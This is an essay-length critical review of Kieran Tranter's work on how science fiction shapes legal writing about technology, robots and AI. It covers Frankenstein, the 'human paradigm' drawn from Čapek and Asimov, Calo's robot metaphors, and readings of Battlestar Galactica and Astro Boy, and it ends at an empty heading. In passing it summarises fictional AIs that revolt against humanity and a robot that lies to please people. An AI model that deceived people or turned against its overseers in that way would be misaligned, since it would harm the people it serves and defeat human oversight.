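# Kieran Tranter on science fiction, robots and how lawyers imagine AI

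## The starting point: Frankenstein's monster and the law that is meant to tame it

Kieran Tranter is an Australian legal scholar who studies how lawyers think about new technology. According to his university staff profile, *Professor Kieran Tranter*, he trained in science and law, joined Griffith University in Queensland in 2003 and moved in 2019 to Queensland University of Technology, where he holds a chair in law, technology and the future.

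Since 2002 Tranter has argued that lawyers who write about a new technology borrow their picture of the future from science fiction. Some borrowing is hard to avoid. A lawyer who proposes a rule for robots has to say what robots will do, and nobody can look that up. Tranter's interest is in where the guess comes from and what else comes with it. These are the main essays, which Tranter wrote alone except where a co-author appears:

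- *Terror in the Texts* (2002), on science fiction and the law of outer space
- *Nomology, Ontology, and Phenomenology of Law and Technology* (2007), the theoretical groundwork
- "Frakking Toasters" (2007), on the television series *Battlestar Galactica*
- "The Speculative Jurisdiction" (2011), on legal writing about space, IVF and virtual worlds (the blog post *science fiction as spur to law* (2012) carries the abstract)
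- a 2023 essay with Goding on the "human paradigm", their name for a set of habits in how people picture robots
- "Hype and cultural imaginary in law and technology" (2024), with Lachlan Robb

A book, *Living in Technical Legality*, came out in 2018.

A *cultural imaginary* is the stock of images and stories about a subject that a society shares. Ours includes the killer robot, which most people could describe from films alone. *Legal personhood* is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it as well as people, so a company can own land and be sued, and it makes sense at least to ask whether a robot could have it too. A *cyborg* is a being part human and part machine. Donna Haraway, an American theorist of science and feminism, took the figure from science fiction in 1985 and used it as a picture of how everyone already lives, not just people with implants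 such as pacemakers.

### Space law and the golden age

*Terror in the Texts* compares American science fiction of the mid-century "golden age" with early space law. In Tranter's reading, both promise cornucopia, or abundance through modern technology, and both reject the opposite picture, dystopia, without escaping it. Tranter concludes that lawyers need a different image of people and technology rather than a better version of the same promise, and ends the essay by proposing the cyborg.

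Tranter later made a stronger historical claim, that the form and content of space law in the 1960s and 1970s responded to hopes and anxieties already present in the 1950s fiction of Isaac Asimov, and of Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth. "Responded to" implies influence, but novelists and space lawyers lived through the same rocket launches and the same Cold War, and could have developed similar hopes and anxieties independently. A resemblance between their texts is therefore not enough to establish influence without evidence that the lawyers read the fiction.

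### The second monster

Five years later Tranter turned to legal scholarship on technology in general, and to the story that seemed to shape it, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. In the novel, the scientist Victor Frankenstein is too absorbed in technique to think about consequences, and he makes a creature that could do good or harm. It rescues a child and reads Milton, but it also murders a bride. Society can only wait to see what the creature will do. Tranter remarks that the novel has no Inquisition or Royal Society whose job is to stop Frankenstein.

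On this account, legal scholars retell the Frankenstein story but add law, which the original lacks. In their version, a new technology appears, its makers aren't thinking about the wider effects, the public is exposed to harm, and law restrains the technology and puts it to use.

The scholars who call for law to tame the monster compare a ban with a licence, or guidelines with a criminal penalty, and ask which will be most effective. They treat law as having no goodness of its own, only the power to produce whatever result its operator selects, which is also how Tranter describes the monster. The lawyer has therefore become the technician, and society has called in a second monster to deal with the first. Tranter calls this view *law as technology*.

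In an article about the 2018 book for Griffith's news site, Tranter wrote more bluntly that people who want law to save them from technology are asking for more technology, so the monster has won. His reading of the novel had changed slightly. In 2007 he treated the rescuer as something lawyers had added to Shelley's plot, but by 2018 he saw a hint of it in the novel itself, since the creature turned murderous through neglect and might have turned out well with rules and care.

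### The Reynolds example

Tranter's worked example is *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), an article by Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. It discusses what governments should do about machines the size of bacteria that could build things atom by atom. Such machines might destroy cancer cells, but they might also attack nerve cells or copy themselves until nothing else was left. Reynolds thought the last outcome, known as "grey goo", was almost impossible by accident.

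Reynolds weighed three policies. A ban would have to be perfect, because the few rogue states that evaded it would gain a monopoly. Military secrecy would push research underground and put cures for disease under the control of Pentagon officials. That left modest regulation alongside open civilian research, roughly what the United States had done with genetic engineering.

Tranter finds the whole pattern in Reynolds's work: a technology that could help or harm, a society that hasn't thought about it, a turn to law, and then a choice among legal instruments based on their costs and benefits. Reynolds closes by hoping that the political system will act wisely. Tranter objects that this leaves the hard part to the political system while treating that system as a black box.

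The part of the reading about instruments fits Reynolds well, but the part about Frankenstein fits less well because the scientists he takes as his model did think about the wider context of their work. They were geneticists who met in 1973 to discuss the dangers of their research, publicly called for a moratorium on the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 drew up guidelines that the government then adopted for the research it funded. In effect, they acted as their own Royal Society. Reynolds wants nanotechnologists to do the same, and he prefers professional culture and self-regulation to hard law wherever possible.

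Reynolds had already noticed the second monster too. He warns that regulation "leads to Frankensteinian results far more often than does science", and one of his examples is a fuel additive that American regulators required for cleaner air and that then polluted groundwater. Tranter doesn't discuss this sentence. It supports his argument in that a lawyer brings up Frankenstein unprompted, but counts against it in that Reynolds does so to warn against law.

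Reynolds, a law professor, provides better evidence of borrowing in pages that Tranter doesn't use. He discusses the fear of Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, that intelligent machines will outcompete humanity into extinction. Reynolds doubts that intelligence has much to do with ruling the world. He supports this doubt by pointing to the headlines and to a fantasy novel, James Branch Cabell's *Jurgen*, whose hero discovers that the all-powerful being who made things as they are is not especially bright.

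Tranter writes that "much" scholarship on law and technology follows the Frankenstein pattern, but gives no count and no rule for choosing Reynolds. One article can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. More examples still wouldn't tie the pattern to Frankenstein, because nearly any article about regulation, even one about fire escapes, has a hazard, an exposed public and a proposed law. The blind scientist would mark an article as descended from Shelley, but the scientists Reynolds holds up as models aren't blind.

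The claim about law as technology is stronger because it does not depend on how common the pattern is or on Shelley. Anyone who treats law as a tool for producing chosen results should explain who chooses them and what makes them good. This applies to Reynolds whether or not it applies to other scholars.

### "So what?"

Tranter expected two objections. One is that a policy adviser might accept the irony but find it useless. In the article, Tranter gives this objection some support from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who thought irony could ground a practical life, and never answers it directly. In a blog version of the argument, *Frankenstein and Law as Technology* (2007), he openly sidesteps it, saying that theory is worthwhile because it reveals unacknowledged assumptions.

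The other objection is that calling law a monster ignores differences of degree. If law is a technology, it is one that people domesticated long ago, like the motor car. Tranter replies that cars are familiar too, yet they were the eleventh leading cause of death in the world in 2002. This is a good reply to the view that familiar things are safe, but the objection was about degree, and Tranter has no figure for licensing schemes comparable to the death toll from cars.

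Tranter relies instead on political theory. If law is only what a sovereign commands (the "nomology" of the title), then nothing inside law limits what a ruler may do with it. Tranter follows the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben in using the Nazi concentration camp to show this. The danger is real, but laboratory safety guidelines are far removed from the camps, and Tranter doesn't explain the steps that connect them.

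Lyria Bennett Moses, then a lecturer at the University of New South Wales, made much the same point in a comment under the blog post. The post was part of an online symposium. In a call that appears on the blog of the forecasting institute IFTF, the organisers had asked whether scholars should keep treating each new technology in isolation or look for a general theory. Bennett Moses agreed that law can do harm and that Frankenstein is a useful reminder of it, but she thought the post still lacked a "so what". A critic of a proposed privacy rule, for example, would have to show what harm that particular rule would do in its particular setting.

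Her own idea of a useful theory was much more modest. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, sets aside the broad sense in which law itself counts as a technology, on the ground that it isn't what most lawyers in the field mean. She then sorts the legal trouble that new technology causes into four kinds:

- New conduct may need new rules, as the physical dangers of railways did.
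- It may be unclear how existing law applies. When IVF arrived, nobody knew whether courts would treat an embryo in a laboratory as a person, as property or as something else.
- An old rule may catch the wrong cases. The law obliged carriers to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which a railway can't easily do.
- An old rule may lose its reason. Courts assumed that a right to cross someone's land was personal unless its holder owned property nearby, an assumption that made little sense for a railway company.

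She argues that one of the main benefits of such a list is that it discourages exaggeration. Most law continues to apply without difficulty. For example, a Massachusetts court readily treated a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams.

Tranter and Bennett Moses were closer on exaggeration than their exchange suggests. If scholars see technology as monstrous partly because they grew up on a story about a monster, pointing this out should make the technology seem less formidable. But Tranter goes on to describe law in equally exaggerated terms. Bennett Moses's scheme helps a lawyer who already knows what the technology does and which rules it disturbs. It is less useful for noticing that a particular picture of the technology, such as an embryo as a tiny person or a robot as a metal servant, has already shaped the question.

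### From Heidegger to the cyborg

To resolve this problem, Tranter turns to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who saw technology less as a collection of machines than as a way of seeing everything, including people, as stock waiting to be used. This is the "ontology" of the title, a claim about what it is to exist in the modern West. It softens the criticism of legal scholars, because if everyone sees the world this way, it would be odd for lawyers to see law differently.

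It also leaves them stuck, because they need some value from outside technology to restrain law as technology, and on Heidegger's account almost nothing remains outside it. Tranter calls the account "total and depressing" in another of the blog posts, *Sovereignty, Heidegger, Haraway* (2007). Heidegger put some hope in art, but Tranter sides with the critic Walter Benjamin, who thought art was also a matter of technique.

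Haraway accepts much of this but does not mourn it. In her view, people live inside technology and have to work out their politics and responsibilities from there. The Frankenstein story then loses its premise, because there is no monster outside society and no society untouched by technology for law to save. Tranter claims only that people can come to understand the danger in detail, not that it goes away.

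Tranter is proposing which picture to think with, and the proposal should probably be judged by what people can do with it. It doesn't set out what legislators should permit. Tranter also doesn't argue in 2007 that robots should have rights, although a lawyer who took the cyborg seriously would find it harder to draw the line between persons and things.

Tranter recommends research that starts from people's experience of living with technology (the "phenomenology" of the title), and he suggests two methods. One is detailed history, after the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who traced how engineers, officials and machines together shaped a project. Tranter had already tried this on the Motor Car Act that the Australian state of Victoria passed in 1909. In *From Theory to Method* (2007), he describes using the automobile club's letters, government archives, parliamentary debates, case law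 and newspapers. Cultural historians had seen the Act as a simple reaction against the car. Tranter found public anxiety, but also the personalities of particular politicians, English models, lobbying by motorists, and a public that celebrated technology and regarded regulation as the most modern way to govern.

The Frankenstein story explains such a law poorly, because many of the people behind it liked the technology. That doesn't refute Tranter, whose claim about the myth concerns scholars rather than parliaments. But the motor car study comes closest to the detail that Bennett Moses was asking for, and it doesn't rely on the Frankenstein story.

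The other method is to read science fiction as evidence, both of how people live with technology and of what lawyers have in mind when they write about it. Legal writers make claims about a future they can't observe, and Tranter calls the authority they assume in doing so the "speculative jurisdiction". He had noticed that articles on human cloning kept returning to *Brave New World*, *Frankenstein*, *The Boys from Brazil* and *Jurassic Park*. He hoped that closer reading of other fictions would give lawyers more stories to think with, and the essay on *Battlestar Galactica* was a first attempt. Explicit references like those in the cloning articles are firmer evidence than the reading of Reynolds, because anyone can count them, whereas finding the hidden shape of *Frankenstein* in an article takes interpretation.

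## Tracing science fiction in what lawyers write about robots

In 2011 Tranter turned from single articles to whole bodies of legal writing in two essays. "The Law and Technology Enterprise" sets out a template for legal scholarship on technology. The scholar imagines what a new technology will do, checks whether existing rules can cope, finds a gap and proposes a reform. In *The Robot and Human Futures*, Goding and Tranter (2023) pick out two features of this template as essential. One is the view of law as a tool for safeguarding the future, which Tranter had already criticised through Frankenstein. The other is imagining what the technology will do, which is necessary because the problem usually hasn't happened yet.

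"The Speculative Jurisdiction" is about where lawyers' imagined futures come from. Tranter found science fiction in legal writing on early space technology, IVF and virtual worlds. According to the abstract in *science fiction as spur to law*, references to science fiction "locate and justify" the lawyers' work and give substance to the futures they project.

Rockets, embryos and online worlds have little in common, so a habit that appears in writing about all of them probably doesn't come from the technologies themselves. But novelists had already written about all three, so a harder test would have included a dull technology, such as food packaging, to see whether lawyers write about it without drawing on fiction.

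The space example also changed. Tranter had earlier pointed to fiction of the 1950s, but the 2011 essay links the first space lawyers, who were writing around 1960, to the space opera of the 1930s and 1940s. Tranter (2024) repeats this link in *The magnitudes of law and science fiction*. The earlier date helps the argument because those stories came out before Sputnik, so their authors can't have been reacting to the same launches as the lawyers.

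In *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law*, Tranter (2017) complains that lawyers who write about "disruption" have no coherent vision of the future. This fits poorly with the idea that science fiction has been supplying them with one. Perhaps they borrow only scraps, such as an image or a mood, rather than a worked-out world. The 2023 article on robots is consistent with that reading, because in it Tranter and Vincent Goding, a legal scholar at the University of the Sunshine Coast, look for habits of picturing robots rather than for plots.

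### Čapek, Asimov and the human paradigm

Goding and Tranter start with two writers who disagreed about robots. English took the word "robot" from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). In the play, a company on an island mass-produces workers of artificial flesh and sells them to factories and armies. The workers revolt and exterminate humanity, sparing one clerk. He later notices that two robots care for each other and declares them the new Adam and Eve.

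Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories began to appear around 1940, objected to the idea that engineers would build dangerous machines without safeguards, and he gave his robots Three Laws. A robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless that would break the First Law. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the first two. The stories are mostly puzzles about how these rules go wrong. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them, and it breaks down when it has to face that the lies hurt them too.

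Čapek's robots kill everyone and Asimov's mostly serve faithfully. Goding and Tranter argue that the two writers nevertheless share three habits, which together make up the *human paradigm*:

- Both worry about human futures. Čapek's humans have fewer and fewer children and then die out, while Asimov's use robots to settle the solar system and live in plenty.
- Both put each robot in a single body. Čapek's robots show that they are less than human by not caring about damage to their bodies, and the last two show that they have changed by starting to care.
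- Both draw a sharp line between robots and humans. Asimov couldn't even state the Three Laws without sorting everyone into one group or the other. The only way across is for a robot to become human, as in his later story *The Bicentennial Man*.

Film and television repeated the habits. People in *Star Wars* buy and sell droids as property. R2-D2 has to plug into a computer to use it, and C-3PO can communicate only by talking. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, repeatedly saves human civilisation and wants to become more human.

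Goding and Tranter argue that stories about networked machines are still about whether humans have a future, only with one big robot in place of many. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a voice, a red light and the whole ship. Skynet in the *Terminator* films and VIKI in the 2004 film *I, Robot* spread through networks and use bodies as disposable instruments. Goding and Tranter add that the climax often gives the bodiless machine a physical core, which the heroes then destroy. This happens to VIKI, but in *Terminator 3* the heroes reach the bunker that should hold Skynet's core and discover that there isn't one.

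A single exception does little damage to a claim about what happens often. I worry more about how easily exceptions can be made to fit the paradigm. It covers robots with bodies, but also robots without them if a core appears at the end of the film. It covers robots that stay apart from humans, but also those that become human, because humanity is then taken to have been their goal all along. *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with an operating system that has no body and threatens nobody's survival, would be hard to fit. Goding and Tranter mention it in a footnote as an example of the kind of relationship that lawyers overlook.

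They describe their own reading of fiction as "surface level". They defend this by arguing that a cultural imaginary consists of what everybody knows, so the famous works and their obvious content are the right evidence. This seems fair, since many people who have never heard of Čapek know the story of the robots that rise up. But it leaves open which parts of that story law professors remember.

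### The three habits in legal writing

The second half of the comparison is *robot law scholarship*, meaning academic legal writing about robots, AI and automated digital technology. The field was tiny until about 2015 and has grown quickly since.

Goding and Tranter illustrate the worry about human futures with, among other examples, a 2019 article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey on legal remedies for harm done by robots, which says that robots "infiltrate deeper into our public spaces, places of work, and even bedrooms". "Infiltrate" suggests spies and invaders, and it does sound like a film. But most of the examples of this habit come from introductions, as Goding and Tranter acknowledge. Writers use introductions to persuade readers that a subject is urgent, and they would do the same in an article about mortgage fraud. Goding and Tranter also concede that there is "nothing challenging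 nor surprising" in human lawyers caring about what happens to humans.

The example of work is even weaker. Goding and Tranter call the fear that robots will replace human labour on a large scale an *R.U.R.* trope, but English textile workers were smashing machines over much the same fear a century before Čapek's play. The best evidence that lawyers draw on science fiction is writing that refers to it openly. One legal scholar asks how to apply Asimov's First Law to sex robots, and another treats Asimov as the origin of robot regulation.

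The main example of the habit of picturing single bodies is a definition by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington whom others in the field often follow. Calo defines robots in the "strongest, fullest sense" as "corporeal objects". Calo (2015) gives a legal reason for this, arguing that robotics joins the free movement of data to "the capacity to do physical harm". He expects this to matter in court, according to a summary by the Strauss Center, a research centre at the University of Texas. Microsoft isn't responsible for the data someone loses in a software glitch, but judges may strike a different balance when a driverless car accident involves "bones, not bits".

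Much of the law of compensation grew up around physical injury, so even a lawyer who had never seen a robot on screen would have good reason to start with machines that can injure people. Goding and Tranter accept that bodies will feature in writing about personal injury. Their better evidence comes from writing about constitutional rights. R. George Wright, asking whether advanced robots could have such rights, assumes that the robots are "corporeal, embodied" and sets aside any that have no physical form, a choice that injury law can't explain. Goding and Tranter also think that scholars neglect cases such as a robot financial adviser that gives negligent advice. That neglect would support their argument if someone measured it.

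The sharp line between robots and humans appears when lawyers use human likeness as a test. On criminal guilt, Goding and Tranter quote Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, who explain that people don't hold robots responsible because they don't recognise robots as "equal to us". This test clearly has legal origins, since criminal courts were comparing defendants with an ordinary adult long before anyone wrote about robots. That comparison is partly why courts excuse small children.

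The test for rights is more interesting because companies hold rights without resembling people, so nothing in law forces a scholar to ask whether a robot is human enough. If scholars keep asking anyway, the question may well come from outside law. But the article that Goding and Tranter quote on "human-like qualities" is weak evidence of this, because it is Katarzyna Ginszt's study of *Blade Runner* and the film *I, Robot*, published in a journal of English studies. As they note, Ryan Abbott, the other author they cite here, argues that the law shouldn't distinguish between AI and humans.

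They are open about other exceptions:

- Ugo Pagallo avoids humanoid images and discusses Vital, an AI that sat on a company's board.
- Susan Morse defines robots broadly enough to include TurboTax, a program for filling in tax returns.
- Casey and Lemley, in a second article, say that many things we call robots or humans are really hybrids.
- Simon Chesterman questions the assumption that humans are the source and purpose of all regulation.

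Goding and Tranter call this tendency an "undercurrent" and point out its limits. Casey and Lemley still want regulators to draw a bright line between robots and humans, and Chesterman thinks it is too early to give up on human centrality. Goding and Tranter don't give a count, though, so readers can't tell whether the tendency is rare or shared by half the field.

Another problem is that Lemley and Casey's 2019 article seems to fit only part of the paradigm. Its use of "infiltrate" is evidence of the first habit, but it defines a robot so broadly that Goding and Tranter list it among the exceptions to the second. The habits that make up a paradigm should occur together. If scholars commonly have one without the others, the three habits are separate and may have separate causes.

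This part of the article ends by claiming that the "human" at the centre of the picture is in practice a man. Goding and Tranter point out that men wrote the famous robot stories, that there is a long line of female-styled robots made for sex, and that lawyers now write a lot about sex robots. They add an older feminist criticism of law, that its standard person (independent, self-contained, holding rights against everyone else) was modelled on privileged white men. That criticism is serious, but it rests on the history of law and doesn't depend on how people have imagined robots.

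The writing on sex robots is mixed evidence that lawyers forget about women. Jeannie Suk Gersen, whom Goding and Tranter quote, does consider them when she asks whether the machines will "magnify human horrors of exploitation, abuse, and rape". The male canon is partly a result of looking only at mainstream science fiction. Goding and Tranter themselves say that other science fiction, including feminist work, pictured things differently.

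### Two other accounts of the lawyer's robot

Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, asked a similar question about American judges. He searched the legal database Westlaw for "robot" and related words in headnotes, the short summaries that editors attach to judgments. He then excluded every case about an actual robot, which left cases in which a judge had used the idea of a robot to say something about a person.

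These judges almost always used "robot" to mean a person without discretion. The Supreme Court of Alabama excused a trial judge's facial expressions on the ground that a judge is "not an automaton or a robot". In an asylum case, a court distrusted a witness who seemed to be "robotically repeating a script". Many of the cases about robotic witnesses involve immigrants, and Calo notes that English may not have been their first language. In a Missouri case from 1950, a boy let a girl who couldn't drive take the wheel of his father's Jeep and called out the turns. She crashed, and the father sued her. The appeal court upheld the jury's verdict for her, reasoning that she had controlled the car "the same as if she had been a robot" and that any negligence was the boy's.

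This robot is very different from the one in the human paradigm. It has no plans for humanity's future, and it isn't even clearly separate from humans, since a girl can become a robot for the length of a drive and then stop being one. Judges and law professors have presumably seen the same films, so the images they share seem to include more than one kind of robot, and which one a lawyer uses may depend on the lawyer's purpose. A judge who wants to move blame from one person to another can use the image of the robot as a puppet, while the robot as a rebel is more useful to a scholar who wants to show that the law faces a new problem.

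Calo thinks the judges' picture is out of date, because modern robots can behave in ways that nobody programmed in detail. Calo (2016) concludes in *Robots in American Law* that jurists in general have the same outdated picture, and expects them to handle new problems badly as a result.

The other comparison is with Richards and Smart (2016), a law professor and a roboticist. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they warn lawyers to reject "at all costs" the idea that robots are "just like people". They call this idea the *Android Fallacy*, and it includes the belief that robots with a human shape are meaningfully different from those without one. According to Calo, they want courts to treat robots as tools, though programmable ones.

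Goding and Tranter share Richards and Smart's dislike of androids, but calling robots tools instead wouldn't satisfy them, because it repeats the third habit by separating humans as owners from robots as property. They would rather lawyers started from lives in which people and digital systems are already mixed. Richards and Smart's advice is narrower and easier to follow, because a court can act on it by ignoring how human the machine looks. Ignoring that may not always be right, though. Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab has argued that the law may one day have to take account of how people respond to robots.

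These writers all assume that a mental picture can change a decision. Calo describes some evidence for this. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of an imaginary city with rising crime. Some read that crime was a virus infecting the city, and 56 per cent of them recommended more law enforcement over social reform. Among those who read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, 74 per cent did. Changing a few words had a large effect, but the subjects were giving a quick opinion on a short text, and a scholar who spends a year on an article has more chances to notice the metaphor.

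### Resemblance and descent

Goding and Tranter call the relation between the legal and cultural pictures of robots a "homology" and say that lawyers inherited theirs. In biology, homology means likeness through common descent. Bats and butterflies both have wings, but they evolved them separately. The similarities between robot law and robot films could also have arisen separately, and what Goding and Tranter credit to Čapek and Asimov could instead come from injury law, criminal law and ordinary human self-interest.

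Lawyers clearly know science fiction. Helberger, Poort and Makhortykh (2020), in *Four tales of sci-fi and information law*, say that it inspires many legal scholars who write about AI and robots, and they list article titles such as "Do Androids Dream of Electric Free Speech?" They were introducing the winners of a science fiction contest that their law institute had run and Calo had helped judge. Travis (2011), in *Making space*, points out that judges have commented on science fiction in their decisions. These examples show that lawyers have encountered science fiction, which the argument requires. But a joke in a title doesn't show that the article's analysis would have been different without the story it alludes to.

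The survey in *The Robot and Human Futures* can't show how common these habits are, just as the Reynolds example couldn't for the Frankenstein pattern. Goding and Tranter say they took works expressly about robot law, but they don't say how they chose among them, how many they used, or how they decided that a passage shows a habit. A reader looking for quotations that show the opposite could probably fill several pages too. Calo's study of judges is better in this respect, since anyone with access to Westlaw can repeat the search. Its weakness, which he admits, is that editors rather than judges write the headnotes.

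A stronger test would be tedious but not very difficult. Someone would have to draw a random sample from all the articles on robots or AI in a legal database over a fixed period, and define each habit in advance. Two people would then code the sampled articles separately and report how often they agreed. There is little existing work to build on. Fish and Haskell (2022), in *Law and Technology in the US Law School Industry*, found no systematic study of how law and technology plays out in American law schools, let alone of the images its scholars use.

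Such a sample could help test the rival explanations. If lawyers write about bodies because of injury law, they should do so less in articles on copyright, banking or constitutional rights. If they do so because of fiction, bodies should still appear in those articles, as they do in Wright's, and perhaps more often where the author cites a film or a novel.

Nearly all the robot law scholarship that Goding and Tranter quote dates from 2015 to 2021, before ChatGPT made an AI without a body the one most people know. Comparing it with later work could also help show whether lawyers follow the technology or the films. If they simply follow the technology, their examples should since have moved from cars and drones to software, but if they follow the films, many should still be writing about machines with arms and legs.

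## Reading single fictions for personhood and responsibility

Goding and Tranter surveyed robot stories without reading them closely, because they wanted the picture that everyone shares. In several other essays, Tranter reads a single fiction closely, looking for ideas about persons and machines that the shared picture leaves out. Tranter places these readings within cultural legal studies, a movement whose members use stories to explore legal theory. A reading of one story can at best give lawyers a new idea, not show what they generally believe, so it makes sense to ask what a lawyer could do with the idea in each essay.

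### Battlestar Galactica: emergency powers and manufactured bodies

In the 2003 remake of *Battlestar Galactica*, humans built intelligent robots, the Cylons, as slaves. The Cylons rebelled, fought a war, agreed to a truce and disappeared. The series begins forty years later, when they return and destroy human society with nuclear missiles. A small group of survivors flees in spaceships to look for Earth. People call the Cylons "toasters", after the old metal models, but the newer ones look exactly like humans and some are living in the fleet.

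The legal theme is emergency power. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides when a state of exception suspends ordinary law. Pil and Galia Kollectiv, in *The Political Theology of Battlestar Galactica*, find many states of exception in the series and borrow Tranter's name for them, "Schmitt in Space". The fleet's commander declares military rule and deposes the president. The survivors' leaders ban abortion to keep the species going. The programme's makers drew heavily on the terrorism, war and torture of the years after September 11, 2001.

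In *"Frakking Toasters" and Jurisprudences of Technology* (2007), Tranter uses the series to argue that legal theory doesn't engage with technology. According to the abstract, the series reveals the problem of the subject "in concrete" for theories of the exception. This seems to mean that such theories describe a ruler dealing with human life in general, while an actual emergency affects particular bodies, some of which, in this fleet, are manufactured.

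The blog Flicker Fusion (2010) quotes a longer summary of the part of the article named after the pilot Starbuck. The equality among the characters gives way to "a violent emphasis on biology", but the biology turns out to be "technologically mediated". The Cylons, for example, are flesh and blood, and one of them has a child with a human, but a Cylon who dies wakes up in a new body. Tranter calls the resulting picture "techno-humanity".

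Any rule that bases people's legal status on what they are made of or where they came from needs officials who can tell the difference. As the Kollectivs point out, once Cylons stop looking like metal hulks, nobody can tell friend from enemy by shape, and the distinction becomes political. Lawyers may have less to learn from this than it seems, since companies are already legal persons without having been born. The plot is more challenging on punishment, because if a court executes a Cylon, the Cylon wakes up on another ship, and it is unclear whether the one who wakes has served the sentence.

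But television writers use reversals to surprise viewers. The Kollectivs remark that just when viewers have made up their minds about a character, the character turns out to be a Cylon, or a human after all. Near the end of the third season, four main characters discover that they are Cylons. Writers who depend on surprise will sooner or later overturn everything they set up as a character's fixed nature, whatever the truth about technology. The reading still yields an idea, but the plot isn't evidence for it.

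### Astro Boy: doing right without becoming human

Tranter returned to the series in *Battlestar Galactica, Technology, and Life*, a chapter of the 2018 book *Living in Technical Legality*. The chapter arrives at "responsibility for becoming", an obscure phrase. Another 2018 chapter, on *Astro Boy*, contains what may be a similar idea, stated more plainly.

Osamu Tezuka's manga began in 1952. In The Story Museum's summary, a roboticist who has lost his son builds a robot with the boy's looks and memories, then realises that it can't be fully human or replace the son. The robot, Atomu in Japanese, becomes a superhero and leads a revolution for robots' equality. Unlike Data in *Star Trek*, Atomu has no wish to be human.

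In *Doing right in the world with 100,000 horsepower*, Tranter (2018) argues that Tezuka's manga is about law in a deeper sense than its crime plots and civil rights stories suggest. Its characters keep struggling against limits built into them. Good and bad in their world come from "choice and doing-in-the-world" rather than from programming or biology, and responsibility comes less from formal duty than from taking part in life. Tranter considers calling this a law of love but, worried that the name sounds paternalistic, stresses play and laughter instead.

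Atomu chooses to behave well, whereas Asimov's robots behave well because engineers put the rules in. Atomu doesn't have to become human before he can make that choice. Atomu's story therefore separates being responsible from being like us, which some writers on robot rights join together.

"Responsibility" can mean two things. A passer-by who looks after an injured stranger takes responsibility, while the driver who hit the stranger is responsible because a court can make the driver pay. Tranter's reading concerns the first sense. To blame a machine in the second sense, a court would have to decide whether the machine can choose at all. Tezuka settles that question for his readers by drawing a boy who plainly can choose.

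### Caprica and Die Buribunken: files that act and people who become files

*Caprica*, a short-lived prequel to *Battlestar Galactica*, tells how the first Cylon came about. A teenager uses the records of her life to build a digital copy of herself, in effect an archive that can act. She dies in a bombing, and her father, a technology magnate, puts the copy into a robot.

In the 2018 chapter "I, Archive", Tranter uses the show to describe the end of law's paper files and their replacement by a digital system with inhuman speed, autonomy and hybridity. He argues that legal theorists should learn how the programming works and focus on "pause moments in the code" that let people take part.

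This is the most practical proposal in these essays. An automated system that cancels driving licences, for example, might have to wait until an official has looked at the case. The pause would be useful only if the official had time to read the file and the power to refuse the cancellation, and each pause slows a system that the agency bought for its speed. The proposal also fits awkwardly with hybridity, because a programmer has to know where the human stops and the code begins to let a human in at a fixed point.

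Schmitt reappears in Tranter's 2019 article, this time as a writer of fiction. Long before he served the Nazi regime, he published *Die Buribunken* (1918), a satire about people who live in order to keep diaries. Tranter and Bikundo describe it in detail in a post about its first full English translation. Every Buribunk must keep a diary for every second of life and submit copies daily. Local councils index the entries by subject and author, so that a card catalogue can locate any fact about anyone. The unnamed narrator delights in this system and declares, "I am therefore a letter on the typewriter of history." Death hardly matters in the story because the archive continues after a person dies.

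Tranter finds the Buribunks useful for picturing a self that exists as information, but he says that people's records today don't add up to one person. Surveillance produces some of them and platform work produces others. People also polish what they post on social media and try to hide activities they don't want to answer for. The resulting "data-doubles", as Tranter calls them, conflict with one another. He still thinks the Buribunks' urge to bring everything into a single consistent record is a real tendency of digital systems.

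The legal issue arises whenever someone uses a file to make a decision about a person. A lender who refuses a loan because of a false entry has in effect judged the double. Data protection law in many countries lets people correct such entries, but that right depends on there being a person outside the file who can say what is true. This is a reason to keep some distinction between people and their data, however mixed the two have become.

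Two later chapters, in *Cultural Legal Studies of Science Fiction*, have less on artificial persons. In one, Tranter finds science fiction in H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law*, a classic of modern legal theory. Hart's book contains an idea that could apply to the Cylons: if people could no longer hurt each other, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. The other chapter is about the "estranged presence of law" in *Star Trek*. In *The collapse and the spiral*, Green, Travis and Tranter (2024) group it with studies of law in other television franchises and put chapters about beings who are "often the object and not the subject of law" in a different part of the book.

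Tranter had earlier used *Battlestar Galactica* and *Astro Boy* to look for a way past fixed natures, but the 2023 survey puts them on the other side of the argument. Goding and Tranter present *Battlestar Galactica* as a retelling of *R.U.R.*, preoccupied with bodies and reproduction, in which humans and Cylons finally form a mixed society with a human culture. They use Atomu as an example of a robot who has a single body and stays separate from humans. The change is partly because *Battlestar Galactica* didn't end until 2009 and the survey deals only with surface features. Still, if the same stories can support either picture, Goding and Tranter need reasons beyond these stories for the alternative they propose.

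### The robot as kin

Goding and Tranter's alternative is *posthuman*, meaning that it rejects the self-contained individual human as the measure of everything. They begin with a machine's location. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body in the living room, but it also sends data to computers elsewhere, where AI systems use the data to shape the algorithms that run the vacuum. They compare this to the king's two bodies, an old legal doctrine that gave the king a mortal natural body and an immortal political one.

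People are spread out in a similar way, as when a human and an automated system share the driving over a journey. Goding and Tranter also return to the feminist criticism of law's standard person, adding that women, children and people of colour have often had to struggle between holding rights and being somebody's property. They conclude that the robot "is kin", so people should neither fear nor subjugate it.

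The mixing is real and doesn't depend on any film. The word "kin" is harder to use, because lawyers know kinship mainly as a source of particular duties, such as supporting a child. Goding and Tranter don't say what duties would follow here or who would owe them.

### The delivery rider in court

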